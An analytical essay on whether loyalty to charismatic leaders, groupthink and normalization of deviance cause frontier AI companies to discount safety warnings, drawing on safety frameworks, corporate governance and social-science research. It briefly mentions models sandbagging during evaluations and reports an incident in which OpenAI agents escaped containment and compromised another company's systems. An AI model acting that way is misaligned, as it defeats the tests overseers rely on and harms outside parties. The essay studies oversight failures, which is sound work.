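# Charismatic leaders, company culture and safety warnings in frontier AI development

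## The claim, and how safety warnings are handled in AI companies

A few companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The best-known Western companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities before release and monitor them afterwards. This work produces safety warnings: test results, monitoring alerts, incidents or staff objections suggesting that going ahead could cause serious harm. Critics, including some former employees, say the companies discount these warnings, giving them less weight than the evidence deserves.

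The criticism is partly about loyalty to leaders and partly about commercial pressure. People who joined a company because they believed in its founder may keep an objection to themselves, or drop it because the founder is confident. Investors, customers and rivals all push the company towards its next release, and the cost of a delay is easy to measure, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain. Either problem could occur without the other. For example, a company whose chief executive isn't charismatic could still rush a release. Research on charismatic leadership, groupthink and the normalization of deviance suggests how both could happen, though most of it comes from other industries.

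Anthropic's history contains both complaints. Several former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict played a role. Five years later, after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, people were asking whether its own safety-first culture could survive in a public company. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. On that view, commercial success is part of the safety strategy. The critics and the company disagree about whether the two conflict under pressure.

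The emphasis on leaders may also be misplaced. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist in early 2025, argues that scarce technical staff hold much of the power, because losing them could be fatal to an AI company. It concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets. Staff power is also a check on a leader only if the staff want to use it that way. In one of the article's own examples, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, and employees got him back by threatening to leave en masse.

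All of this matters more because companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train or release, and whether to act on a warning. The law and policy site Just Security argued in 2026 that democratic control over frontier AI is inadequate, and that the US government depends on companies it does not regulate. But in June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model after the company, as Semafor put it, "brushed off" White House concerns that users could get around its guardrails. California and the European Union also now require companies to publish their safety procedures and report some incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked governments to regulate models at least as seriously as cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pro-Regulation Message Is Good Marketing Because It’s Sincere. We Should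 Listen*.

### Evaluations and safety frameworks

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give it hacking exercises, or compare how far novices get on a laboratory task with and without its help. The main difficulty is getting the model to show its full ability, since better prompts and tools often bring out skills that an earlier test missed. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats a one-time test as a lower bound on capability. The document, published in May, describes the company's procedures to show how they fit Californian and European law.

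A safety framework is a company's published rules on which capabilities or test results require safeguards, delay or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compared twelve of them. As of March 2025, nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting a deployment, and seven gave conditions for halting development. Companies have revised their rules since, but the count shows that a framework need not contain a rule for stopping.

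OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does contain one. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, where the harm could be on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it meaningfully helps a novice who is trying to make a known biological threat. OpenAI may then deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had placed at that level, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. eWeek's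 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by then OpenAI was already preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

The rules themselves make allowances for competition. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy warns that if Anthropic paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The blog vizierprime, which quotes the clause, interprets it as a statement that Anthropic will not stop unless others do. That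 goes further than the quoted words, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own. A company can therefore proceed because of its rivals and still be following its framework, which makes commercial momentum hard to detect by looking for broken rules.

### The path of a warning

OpenAI has published enough about its procedures for outsiders to trace a warning through them. Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives novices real help towards making a known biological weapon.

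The finding goes to a team that interprets it. Test scores are only proxies for the dangerous ability. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has, so the team may consult outside experts or run slower, more expensive tests. The conclusion is what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. This step depends on who is there to interpret the results, which is disputed at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

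A warning about a model already in use takes a different route at first. It may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, grade its severity, and notify the relevant teams. Investigators look for the root cause, and the company checks whether the law requires it to report the incident.

For a release, the evidence goes next to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend changes. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive's office also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The office can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework.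 Members are supposed to keep their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review a decision, which the board can then reverse. An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 strengthened this step. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the committee can now halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is substantial on paper, but its use depends on the committee learning of the problem in time and being willing to contradict the chief executive.

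Anthropic's equivalent process is less clear. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required a dangerous release to be referred to the board.

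### Four ways a warning can fail

A warning can fail because nobody notices the problem. The evaluation may miss the dangerous ability, or the model may underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Either can happen without loyalty or greed. Commercial momentum can still contribute, for instance by shortening testing, but to tell whether it did, an outsider would need to know what a longer test would have found.

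Someone may also notice a problem, but the information isn't passed on. A tester's doubts may be left out of a summary, or a team may receive an alert without knowing that another team has seen the same thing. People could also stay silent because they fear disappointing a leader. To guard against this, OpenAI allows any employee to report a suspected breach of the framework, and employees can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. These measures help most when people already suspect that something is wrong.

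The people responsible may also receive the information and judge it minor. Thresholds that rest on holistic judgment allow this, as does grading incidents by severity. Loyalty and momentum are plausible influences on that judgment, but their effect is difficult to show, because many results really are ambiguous and a motivated judgment that a result is ambiguous looks much like an honest one.

Finally, the decision-maker can understand the warning and overrule it. This failure attracts the most public attention and is probably the easiest to document, because it tends to leave a disagreement between identifiable people. That visibility is a reason for caution when counting cases, since a company whose staff never object would have no overruled warnings and could be much more dangerous than a company that has some.

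### Why an overruled warning may be a false alarm

Many warnings are wrong, and a company that stopped for every one would never release anything. Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 planned releases would cause serious harm, and that testers raise an alarm for 90% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. They will raise 4.5 correct alarms on average and 19 false ones. In terms of odds:

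odds of harm after an alarm = (5 / 95) × (0.90 / 0.20) ≈ 0.24

which is a probability of about 19%. An executive who overruled every alarm would be right about the facts four times out of five.

That does not make overruling the right decision. If a delay would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the harm times its size exceeds the cost of the delay. At a probability of 19%, the harm only has to be a little over five times as large as the cost. Thousands of deaths clearly outweigh a few weeks of lost sales by more than that.

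Discounting in the strict sense affects the second bracket in the formula. An executive who treats the alarm as half as informative as it is arrives at a probability of about 11%, and would then delay only for a harm more than nine times the cost of delaying. Another executive could read the evidence correctly but make the same decision because they care more about revenue. To tell these decisions apart from each other, and from a sound rejection of the warning, an outsider needs a record of what people knew at the time and the reasons they gave. It also helps to know whether the company applied the same standard when less money was at stake, or changed the standard after seeing the result. The absence of a disaster afterwards is only weak evidence that the decision was sound, since at these odds most reckless decisions don't lead to disaster either.

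Companies do sometimes act on weak or inconvenient evidence. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. In September 2026 it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A fair estimate of how often companies overrule warnings has to count decisions like these too.

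### Who leads the companies, and who could remove them

In December 2026 Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta, where shares with extra votes have long given him a majority of shareholder votes. The board could in principle dismiss him, but he could then replace the board. Elon Musk leads xAI, which has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX issued the final prospectus for its stock-market listing on 12 June, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Musk held well over half of SpaceX's votes before the listing, so removing him very likely still requires his consent. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform complains that policymakers have weakened the checks on corporate insiders just as companies like SpaceX go public. By contrast, Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind as a division of Google, and Google's management could replace him.

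Sam Altman leads OpenAI. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the commercial company since October 2025. It can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, who can dismiss Altman. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board.

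Anthropic's board could dismiss Dario Amodei, who leads the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders hold these votes through a single share, which disappears if the company holding it has fewer than three founders left for 90 days.

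The trust's majority depends on one designated seat out of its four. Without that seat, the trust has three directors, the same number as the founders. When the trust appoints the director for that seat, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. If the trustees tried to replace the board in order to remove Dario Amodei, the outcome could depend on how Anthropic's employees voted.

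## Three theories of how warnings lose force

Three theories from sociology and psychology, all much older than frontier AI, bear directon how AI companies come to ignore warnings. In these theories, warnings lose force because followers have faith in a leader, because members of a close group want to agree, or because people gradually accept a flaw that hasn't yet caused a disaster. A simple rule for when to stop makes the theories easier to compare.

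### A rule for stopping

With p for the probability of serious harm, H for its size and C for the cost of stopping in the same units, the earlier test for a worthwhile delay becomes

p × H > C

With invented values of H = 1,000 and C = 10, a company should stop work if p is above 1%. Its staff initially put p at 0.2%, so they carry on. A tester then reports a result that is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, which multiplies the odds of harm by ten and raises p to about 2%. The expected harm is now about 20, twice C, so work should stop.

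Decision-makers can wrongly continue for several reasons, and an outsider sees the same decision each time. They may credit the result with a factor of only three and arrive at 0.6%. They may believe the result fully, but if a delay feels like a loss of 30, their threshold is 3%. Or they may count only the harm that would fall on the company itself. If that is a quarter of the total, their expected loss is about 5.

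A very strong warning would still work despite these errors. If the result multiplied the odds by 100, p would be about 17%. Decision-makers who multiplied the odds by only 30 would still arrive at nearly 6%, and would stop even if the delay felt like 30. So the theories matter mainly for ambiguous warnings, which probably include most warnings about AI models.

### Charisma

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three kinds of authority in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922). Rational authority rests on rules and offices, traditional authority on custom, and charismatic authority on a person. Followers treat a charismatic leader as "endowed with supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers". Weber thought such leaders emerge in times of distress and break with established rules, and that bureaucracy takes over again as their influence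 fades.

Like a bureaucratic rule, a threshold in a safety framework should bind whoever is in charge. But devoted followers look to their leader for guidance, and may accept an exception because of who asks for it.

Weber was vague about what the leader's gift consists of. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that he saw charisma as a status that depends more on followers' recognition than on the leader's magnetism. Many later researchers defined charisma by its effects, which makes the theory circular because followers' devotion is used both to define charisma and as the effect it explains. Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016), in *Charisma*, criticise this habit and also object to equating charisma with transformational leadership, a broader concept that includes coaching and attention to individuals, and that researchers usually measure by giving subordinates a questionnaire.

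Their own definition of charisma is "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". Economists use "signalling" to mean visible behaviour from which observers infer things they can't check directly. By this definition, a speaker can be charismatic without persuading anyone. Researchers can also measure charisma without asking followers, by counting the metaphors, stories and moral statements in a speech.

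Antonakis and colleagues describe how these signals can lead to deference. The leader justifies a mission in terms of right and wrong, makes it vivid through symbols, and shows conviction through emotion. If the message fits the audience's values, the leader seems to embody the group. People then infer that the leader is also wise, brave and competent, and give the leader the benefit of the doubt when the situation is uncertain. People who don't share those values may loathe the same leader. This deference can arise even when the signals are inaccurate, since someone can speak movingly about a mission and still judge its risks poorly.

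Deference leads to a discounted warning through one more step, which the review does not discuss. Suppose the leader tells an engineer that an alarming test result is nothing to worry about. The engineer believes that the leader would dismiss 90% of harmless problems but only 27% of dangerous ones, so the reassurance is evidence of safety. The warning alone would have multiplied the engineer's odds of danger by ten. With the reassurance, the odds only triple, and work continues.

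If the leader is that discerning, the engineer has reasoned correctly. But it would be a mistake to infer discernment from conviction and good speeches. A leader who dismisses every warning gives no information about any of them, so the factor should stay at ten. The appeal to a mission can also affect C, because staff who believe that humanity's future depends on their company finishing first will see a delay as very harmful, even if they understand the warning perfectly.

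One objection is that people attribute charisma to leaders because they succeed. Jacquart and Antonakis, in *When does charisma matter for top-level leaders?*, review evidence that observers credit leaders with results they did not cause. For example, US oil companies paid their chief executives more when profits rose, even though the profits depended on the oil price. Agle, Nagarajan and colleagues (2006), in *Does CEO charisma matter?*, surveyed 770 senior managers working under 128 chief executives of major US corporations. Good company performance was associated with higher charisma ratings afterwards, but higher ratings were not associated with better performance later.

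I think this objection is strong against ratings but weaker against counts of what a leader said before the success. It also makes loyalty and commercial momentum hard to separate. If a booming company makes its founder look charismatic, staff who defer to the founder may really be responding to the boom.

Jacquart and Antonakis also propose that charisma counts most when results are unclear, because observers rely on clear results when they have them. They found this pattern in US presidential elections and in an experiment on retaining chief executives. Their theory is about choosing leaders, so it doesn't directly cover trust in a leader's technical judgment. If it does extend that far, charisma should count more in judgments about safety than in judgments about products. Revenue shows fairly quickly whether a founder was right about a product, but a year without a catastrophe is weak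 evidence about whether the founder was right about the risk.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis studied why talented advisers approved disastrous policies, such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In *Groupthink*, he blames a drive for agreement that becomes strong enough to override realistic appraisal of the alternatives.

His model starts with preconditions, which *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) sets out. The group must be at least moderately cohesive, though cohesion alone is not enough. Structural faults add to the danger: the group is insulated, its leader pushes a preferred option, it has no norm of methodical procedure, and its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. So does stress, when members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or when they have lost confidence because of recent failures, a task that seems too difficult,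 or a choice with no morally right answer.

Janis lists eight symptoms, with examples mostly from the advisers of Presidents Kennedy and Johnson:

- Members feel invulnerable. Kennedy's advisers assumed they could hide the American role in the invasion, and kept believing it after news of the plan leaked.
- They rationalise warnings away. Some of Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was another four weeks.
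- They take the group's morality for granted. Senator William Fulbright gave a speech to Kennedy's group against the invasion, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions.
- They stereotype opponents. Kennedy's group thought Cuba's air force so weak that obsolete bombers could destroy it in one surprise attack.
- They put pressure on doubters. Johnson greeted one adviser as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".
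- They censor themselves. The historian Arthur Schlesinger objected to the invasion in a memorandum but said little in the meetings.
- They mistake silence for agreement. Kennedy and two of his senior secretaries had quite different assumptions about the invasion plan, but did not discover this.
- Some appoint themselves "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome information. Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that he should not push it any further.

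A group with most of these symptoms makes predictable mistakes. It considers few options, often only two. It doesn't reconsider its preferred option when new risks emerge, or look for ways to reduce the drawbacks of a rejected one. Members neglect experts in their own organisation, prefer facts that support the plan, and prepare no fallback. In terms of the rule, they never work out p properly, and they may overestimate C because nobody has looked for a way to stop that has a lower C.

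Janis thought that members of very cohesive groups suppress their doubts mostly because they have absorbed the group's norms and come to believe in the plan. They have less reason to fear punishment because they feel accepted. A promise not to retaliate therefore does little to draw warnings from members who no longer have doubts.

According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), Clark McCauley later reanalysed the historical cases of groupthink and concluded that in two of the six, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, people went along in public without being convinced. Paul 't Hart, who studied the Iran–Contra affair, argued that groupthink doesn't require team spirit, because strong ties to the leader can produce "anticipatory compliance", in which people do what they expect the leader to want. When that happens, groupthink is hard to distinguish from the effects of charisma.

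The full model has weak support. Tetlock and colleagues coded accounts of ten historical decisions, and Esser reports that they found the drive for agreement strongly linked to structural and procedural faults but only weakly linked to cohesion and stress. Aldag goes much further, arguing that the idea survives because it makes a good story and citing, among other evidence, a laboratory test that supported only 2 of 23 predictions. Some studies even found more dissent in more cohesive groups.

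Aldag also complains that people now call any bad group decision groupthink. Janis reserved the term for groups that showed practically all the symptoms, along with the preconditions and the decision faults, and he had very stressful decisions in mind. An AI company could plausibly meet several of the preconditions, because confidentiality insulates its staff and many of them joined with similar beliefs about AI. But a routine release review isn't the kind of crisis Janis studied. The narrower claim, that insulated groups with a partisan leader and no set procedure examine their plans badly, has better support and doesn't depend on the rest of the model.

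### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, because she thought it was a case of misconduct. The official commission had reported that managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan explains in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she changed her mind after reading the archives. The commission was angry, for instance, that managers had repeatedly "waived" a restriction on launching, but she found that a waiver at NASA was a formal document that managers signed after an additional review, so they had followed the rules.

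She then reconstructed nine years of decisions about the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and found that the same sequence kept recurring:

1. Engineers found damage that the design had not predicted, a signal of potential danger.
2. NASA officially recognised the problem.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Managers and engineers officially accepted the risk.
5. NASA launched.

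When the shuttle came back, the accepted damage became a precedent for the next decision, so the standard moved without anyone choosing to move it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each review accepts damage 20% worse than the last. After six rounds the organisation accepts about three times the original damage, although no single step looked large. Reviewers were comparing each problem with the previous one, while a comparison with the original standard would have shown the change.

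The pattern of signals made this easier. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, calls some signals mixed, because several undamaged flights followed a damaged one and seemed to show that a repair had worked. Others were weak, such as damage after a cold spell that engineers did not expect to recur. By mid-1985 erosion had become routine, occurring on every flight, so engineers took it as confirmation that they understood the joint. They also believed a second seal would hold if the first failed.

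Some of this is ordinary learning. An organisation that never reclassified an anomaly as harmless could not operate an experimental machine. But people who treat a safe record as proof that a flaw is harmless give the record far too much weight. If a flaw destroys one flight in fifty, 24 flights in a row will still all return safely about 62% of the time (0.98 to the power of 24). So if a flaw is either that dangerous or harmless, 24 safe returns should reduce the odds that it is dangerous by only a little over a third.

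Vaughan attributes the pattern's persistence to two features of the organisation. The first is production pressure, which mostly worked without explicit orders because managers and engineers had learned in their profession to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster, whereas eroding O-rings had no serious economic consequences. NASA did stop flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. But as Vaughan notes in *System Effects*, it could not delay the schedule to thoroughly analyse ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

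The other is structural secrecy, the loss of safety information through division of labour and reporting lines. The O-ring damage was widely known at NASA, but information about how serious it might be was lost. Engineers argued about the risks all day at the lowest level of the launch review. By the top level, their discussion had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes, without the contradictory data. The safety staff could not correct this because they depended on the same engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

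This differs from deliberately trading safety for profit. An executive who does that knows that p is 2% and continues anyway, because the delay is expensive or because someone else will suffer most of the harm. The managers and engineers Vaughan studied believed that p was low. A fine can change the executive's calculation, but it won't do much to people who think they are already safe.

But Vaughan's own evidence doesn't entirely rule out deliberate choice. *The Cog in the Machine*, a review of her book on the launch, quotes her statement that top administrators cut the budget for safety staff and reduced testing requirements. Someone near the top may therefore have made a conscious trade-off that staff further down experienced as normal working conditions, and an inquiry that interviewed only the engineers could miss that decision.

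### What each theory predicts about objections

The theories predict different behaviour when someone sees a problem. The table adds deliberate trading for comparison. Some entries are inferences, because research on charisma has rarely dealt with safety warnings.

| Theory | What goes wrong in the rule | Who objects | Whether they say so | How others answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charisma | Followers count the leader's confidence as evidence of safety, or feel that delay betrays the mission | People who don't share the leader's values or have lost faith | Believers rarely do; sceptics may object openly or leave | The leader reassures them or appeals to the mission |
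| Groupthink | Members explain the warning away or never hear it | Outsiders, and insiders with private doubts | Privately or on paper, seldom in the meeting | Colleagues rationalise, apply pressure or keep the objection from the leader |
| Normalization of deviance | Past acceptance lowers p and makes each new anomaly look expected | Specialists close to the problem, often after accepting it before | Yes, through official channels and in technical language | Reviewers ask for more data and cite precedent |
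| Deliberate trading | C outweighs the share of H that the company would bear | Staff who understand the risk | Yes, unless they fear retaliation | Executives cite cost or schedule, or conceal the warning |

The most useful evidence is probably a record of how one person behaved over time. An engineer who approved a flaw for years and then objected fits normalization much better than groupthink. Schlesinger, who objected on paper but stayed quiet in meetings, fits groupthink. Silence is much less informative, because it could mean devotion, self-censorship, or that nothing was wrong.

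A formal review that rejects an objection is also ambiguous. Normalization predicts it, but so does a well-run safety process facing a false alarm.

### Do AI companies fit Vaughan's theory?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the conditions Vaughan described are present in frontier AI companies. Their paper, published in September, describes itself as the first sustained attempt to apply this research to those companies. The idea had already appeared in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), which discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger about companies that let unreliable model output trigger important actions because "it worked last time". Rehberger wrote mainly about security against attackers, whereas Barkett and colleagues write about how whole companies make safety decisions.

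They look for four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They illustrate these with *Challenger*, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and argue that all four now operate together in AI companies. If they are right, a company could complete every evaluation its framework requires and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens in how people interpret the results.

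The evidence for the four varies a lot. Competition is plainly intense, so production pressure exists. But Barkett and colleagues also say that the burden of proof has shifted to people arguing for caution. They cite four works on AI competition, three of which date from 2014 to 2018, before the companies had safety frameworks. None of these works documents a particular release decision. There is also evidence against the claim as a general rule. OpenAI has applied safeguards to models when it merely could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold, which puts the burden of proof on people arguing for speed.

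On false assurance, they argue that each model released without catastrophe makes it harder to ask for stricter standards for the next. That is plausible, and the arithmetic about safe flights applies. They add that the danger is no longer hypothetical, pointing to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another company's systems. However, the incident is only the first step in Vaughan's sequence. Showing normalization would also require evidence that the company reviewed the incident, accepted the risk, carried on, and then used that decision as a precedent for accepting something worse.

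Their case for structural secrecy relies partly on safety researchers who left and said publicly that their companies put products ahead of safety. These accounts may be true, but if leaders heard the objection and chose the product, the information reached them. That fits deliberate trading, or an honest disagreement about the risk, better than Vaughan's account, in which a warning's seriousness gets lost on the way up.

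The comparison with oversight is stronger in one respect, because AI companies largely judge their own compliance, much as Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator. But "erosion" seems the wrong word. Aviation had an established regulator that came to rely on the manufacturer, while frontier AI started with very little independent oversight, and California and the European Union have recently added some. Weak oversight can be dangerous without any drift, but then the theory isn't needed to explain the danger.

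Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised safety policies could equally come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. They say that full evidence of normalization appears only after the disaster. They note that an O-ring can be inspected and its erosion measured, whereas it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is an anomaly at all. They concede that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness is enough.

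The choice of cases is another limit. They picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases cannot show how often such dynamics end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in every industry it covered. But that review collected studies that already applied the concept, so it also gives little evidence of how common the problem is, or of how many organisations accepted an anomaly and turned out to be right.

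Their best contribution may be a proposed test, in which researchers would collect successive versions of each company's safety policy and record whether each change made the rules stricter or looser, and what had happened shortly before. If the company is learning, changes should follow new safety information. If it is normalizing, the rules should loosen after competitive events, and clauses that allow for competition should become more entrenched.

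The existing policies offer mixed evidence for this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both contain clauses about rivals, which would count under the test. But the companies state these clauses openly and give reasons for them, so they look more like a conscious judgment about C than a standard that slipped unnoticed.

The test is also hard to apply. A rival's release both adds competitive pressure and shows what models can do, so the two explanations often predict a change at the same time. There are also few revisions to count. OpenAI, for example, published its framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. And a looser rule may be correct if the old one was based on a mistaken fear. I still expect the test to be informative where a company weakened a specific threshold soon after a rival's release and could cite no new safety evidence.

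Even a clear result would support only the half of the criticism that concerns commercial momentum, because normalization can happen without bad intent or a charismatic founder. A company could replace its chief executive with an uncharismatic administrator and keep the same schedule, reporting lines and precedents. To show that loyalty to a leader also weakens warnings, researchers would have to compare how people treat the same warning under different leaders.

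## Experiments on leaders, groups and near misses

Researchers have come fairly close to that comparison in the laboratory. Some give people the same message but vary how charismatically the speaker delivers it or what the audience believes about the speaker. Others give groups the same evidence but vary the kind of leader, or describe the same risky decision with different outcomes.

### Charismatic speeches

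The most careful experiments on charisma measure effort. In *Just Words?*, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021) hired 106 temporary workers in Birmingham, England, through an agency to stuff envelopes for a hospital's fundraising campaign. Before taking the materials home, the workers heard a five-minute talk about why the job mattered. The same professional actor gave two versions with nearly the same content. The plain version contained 16 devices such as metaphors, contrasts and rhetorical questions, and the charismatic version contained 44. A third group heard the plain version but also earned a bonus of 12 pence for every envelope after the 220th.

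Workers returned 231 envelopes on average after the plain speech, 271 after the charismatic one, and 278 with the bonus. The charismatic speech raised output by 17%, about as much as the bonus did, without extra wages. The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. If the two speeches were equally effective, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or nearly 6% if people briefed in the same session influenced each other.

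The workers also had to check each letter for printing faults, so the experiment offers slight evidence on whether inspired people get careless. Those who heard the inspiring talk apparently didn't, since they passed 90% of the quality checks, compared with 86% for those who heard the plain talk. But the researchers opened only three envelopes per worker, and the speaker hadn't told anyone that the faults were unimportant, which would have been a harder test.

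To find out when the effect appears, the researchers moved to a game with students in Lausanne. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round a player received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, with this result:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contribution

For each point a player contributes, that player loses 0.6 points after the return and the other three gain 0.4 each. Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything. Before the first round, the students watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute.

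| Task | People in the experiment | After the plain speech | After the charismatic speech | Chance of so large a gap if the speeches worked equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes, speech heard in a group | 106 | 231 envelopes | 271 envelopes | 4% |
| Game, video watched alone | 436 | 10.1 points | 11.2 points | 35% |
| Game with donations to a children's hospital, video watched alone | 300 | 13.6 points | 13.9 points | 77% |
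| Game with donations, video watched together | 228 | 13.6 points | 16.1 points | 3% |

In the games, charisma clearly mattered only when the students watched together, in silence, on one television. That contrast is tentative, because the difference between the last two rows could be chance (about a 10% probability). The two groups that watched together gave similar amounts in the first round, but contributions then fell faster after the plain speech. The students' initial guesses about what others would give also barely differed, so Antonakis and colleagues suspect that the charismatic speech built a shared identity that helped groups keep cooperating. In a separate study, they added charismatic devices to written appeals from fellow students, and this had no effect.

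If the pattern holds, a founder's address to the assembled staff probably motivates them more than a memo would. But people can work harder for a cause without changing their beliefs about the facts. Participants in these experiments were never asked to estimate a danger, so the results don't show whether charisma lowers p in the stopping rule.

There is some evidence that what leaders say can make people behave worse. Antonakis and colleagues cite an experiment that d'Adda and others published in 2017, in which letting leaders communicate with their followers often led to more cheating.

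### Awe and scrutiny

A leader's reassurance can weaken a warning only if followers examine that reassurance less critically than they would a colleague's. Two sets of experiments seem relevant, though neither tests this directly.

*The awestruck effect* (Menges, Kilduff and colleagues, 2015) studied whether people hide their emotions around charismatic leaders. The participants were several hundred people at universities and companies in Germany and Switzerland, according to a University of Cambridge summary. TED Ideas' *The dark side of charisma* (2017) describes two of the three experiments. In one, students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general. A camera then recorded their faces as they watched a clip of either a couple reuniting or a couple losing a friend. Students who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion, whichever clip they saw.

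In the other, students imagined having worked for six months under a boss described as more or less charismatic, or more or less attentive to individuals. They read that senior managers had either welcomed or dropped a project the students had spent months on, and filled in a questionnaire about how they handled their emotions. Students with the more charismatic boss reported suppressing their emotions more, after good news as well as bad. Those with the more attentive boss tended to report suppressing them less.

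Menges argues that keeping a straight face takes mental effort, which leaves less for scrutinising what the leader says. That may be right, but it is an inference from other research on suppressing emotion. The experiments measured how much emotion people showed or reported hiding, and didn't test whether they accepted bad arguments. A simpler consequence, at least as relevant to warnings, is that if an engineer hides their worry in a meeting out of awe, colleagues can more easily mistake silence for agreement.

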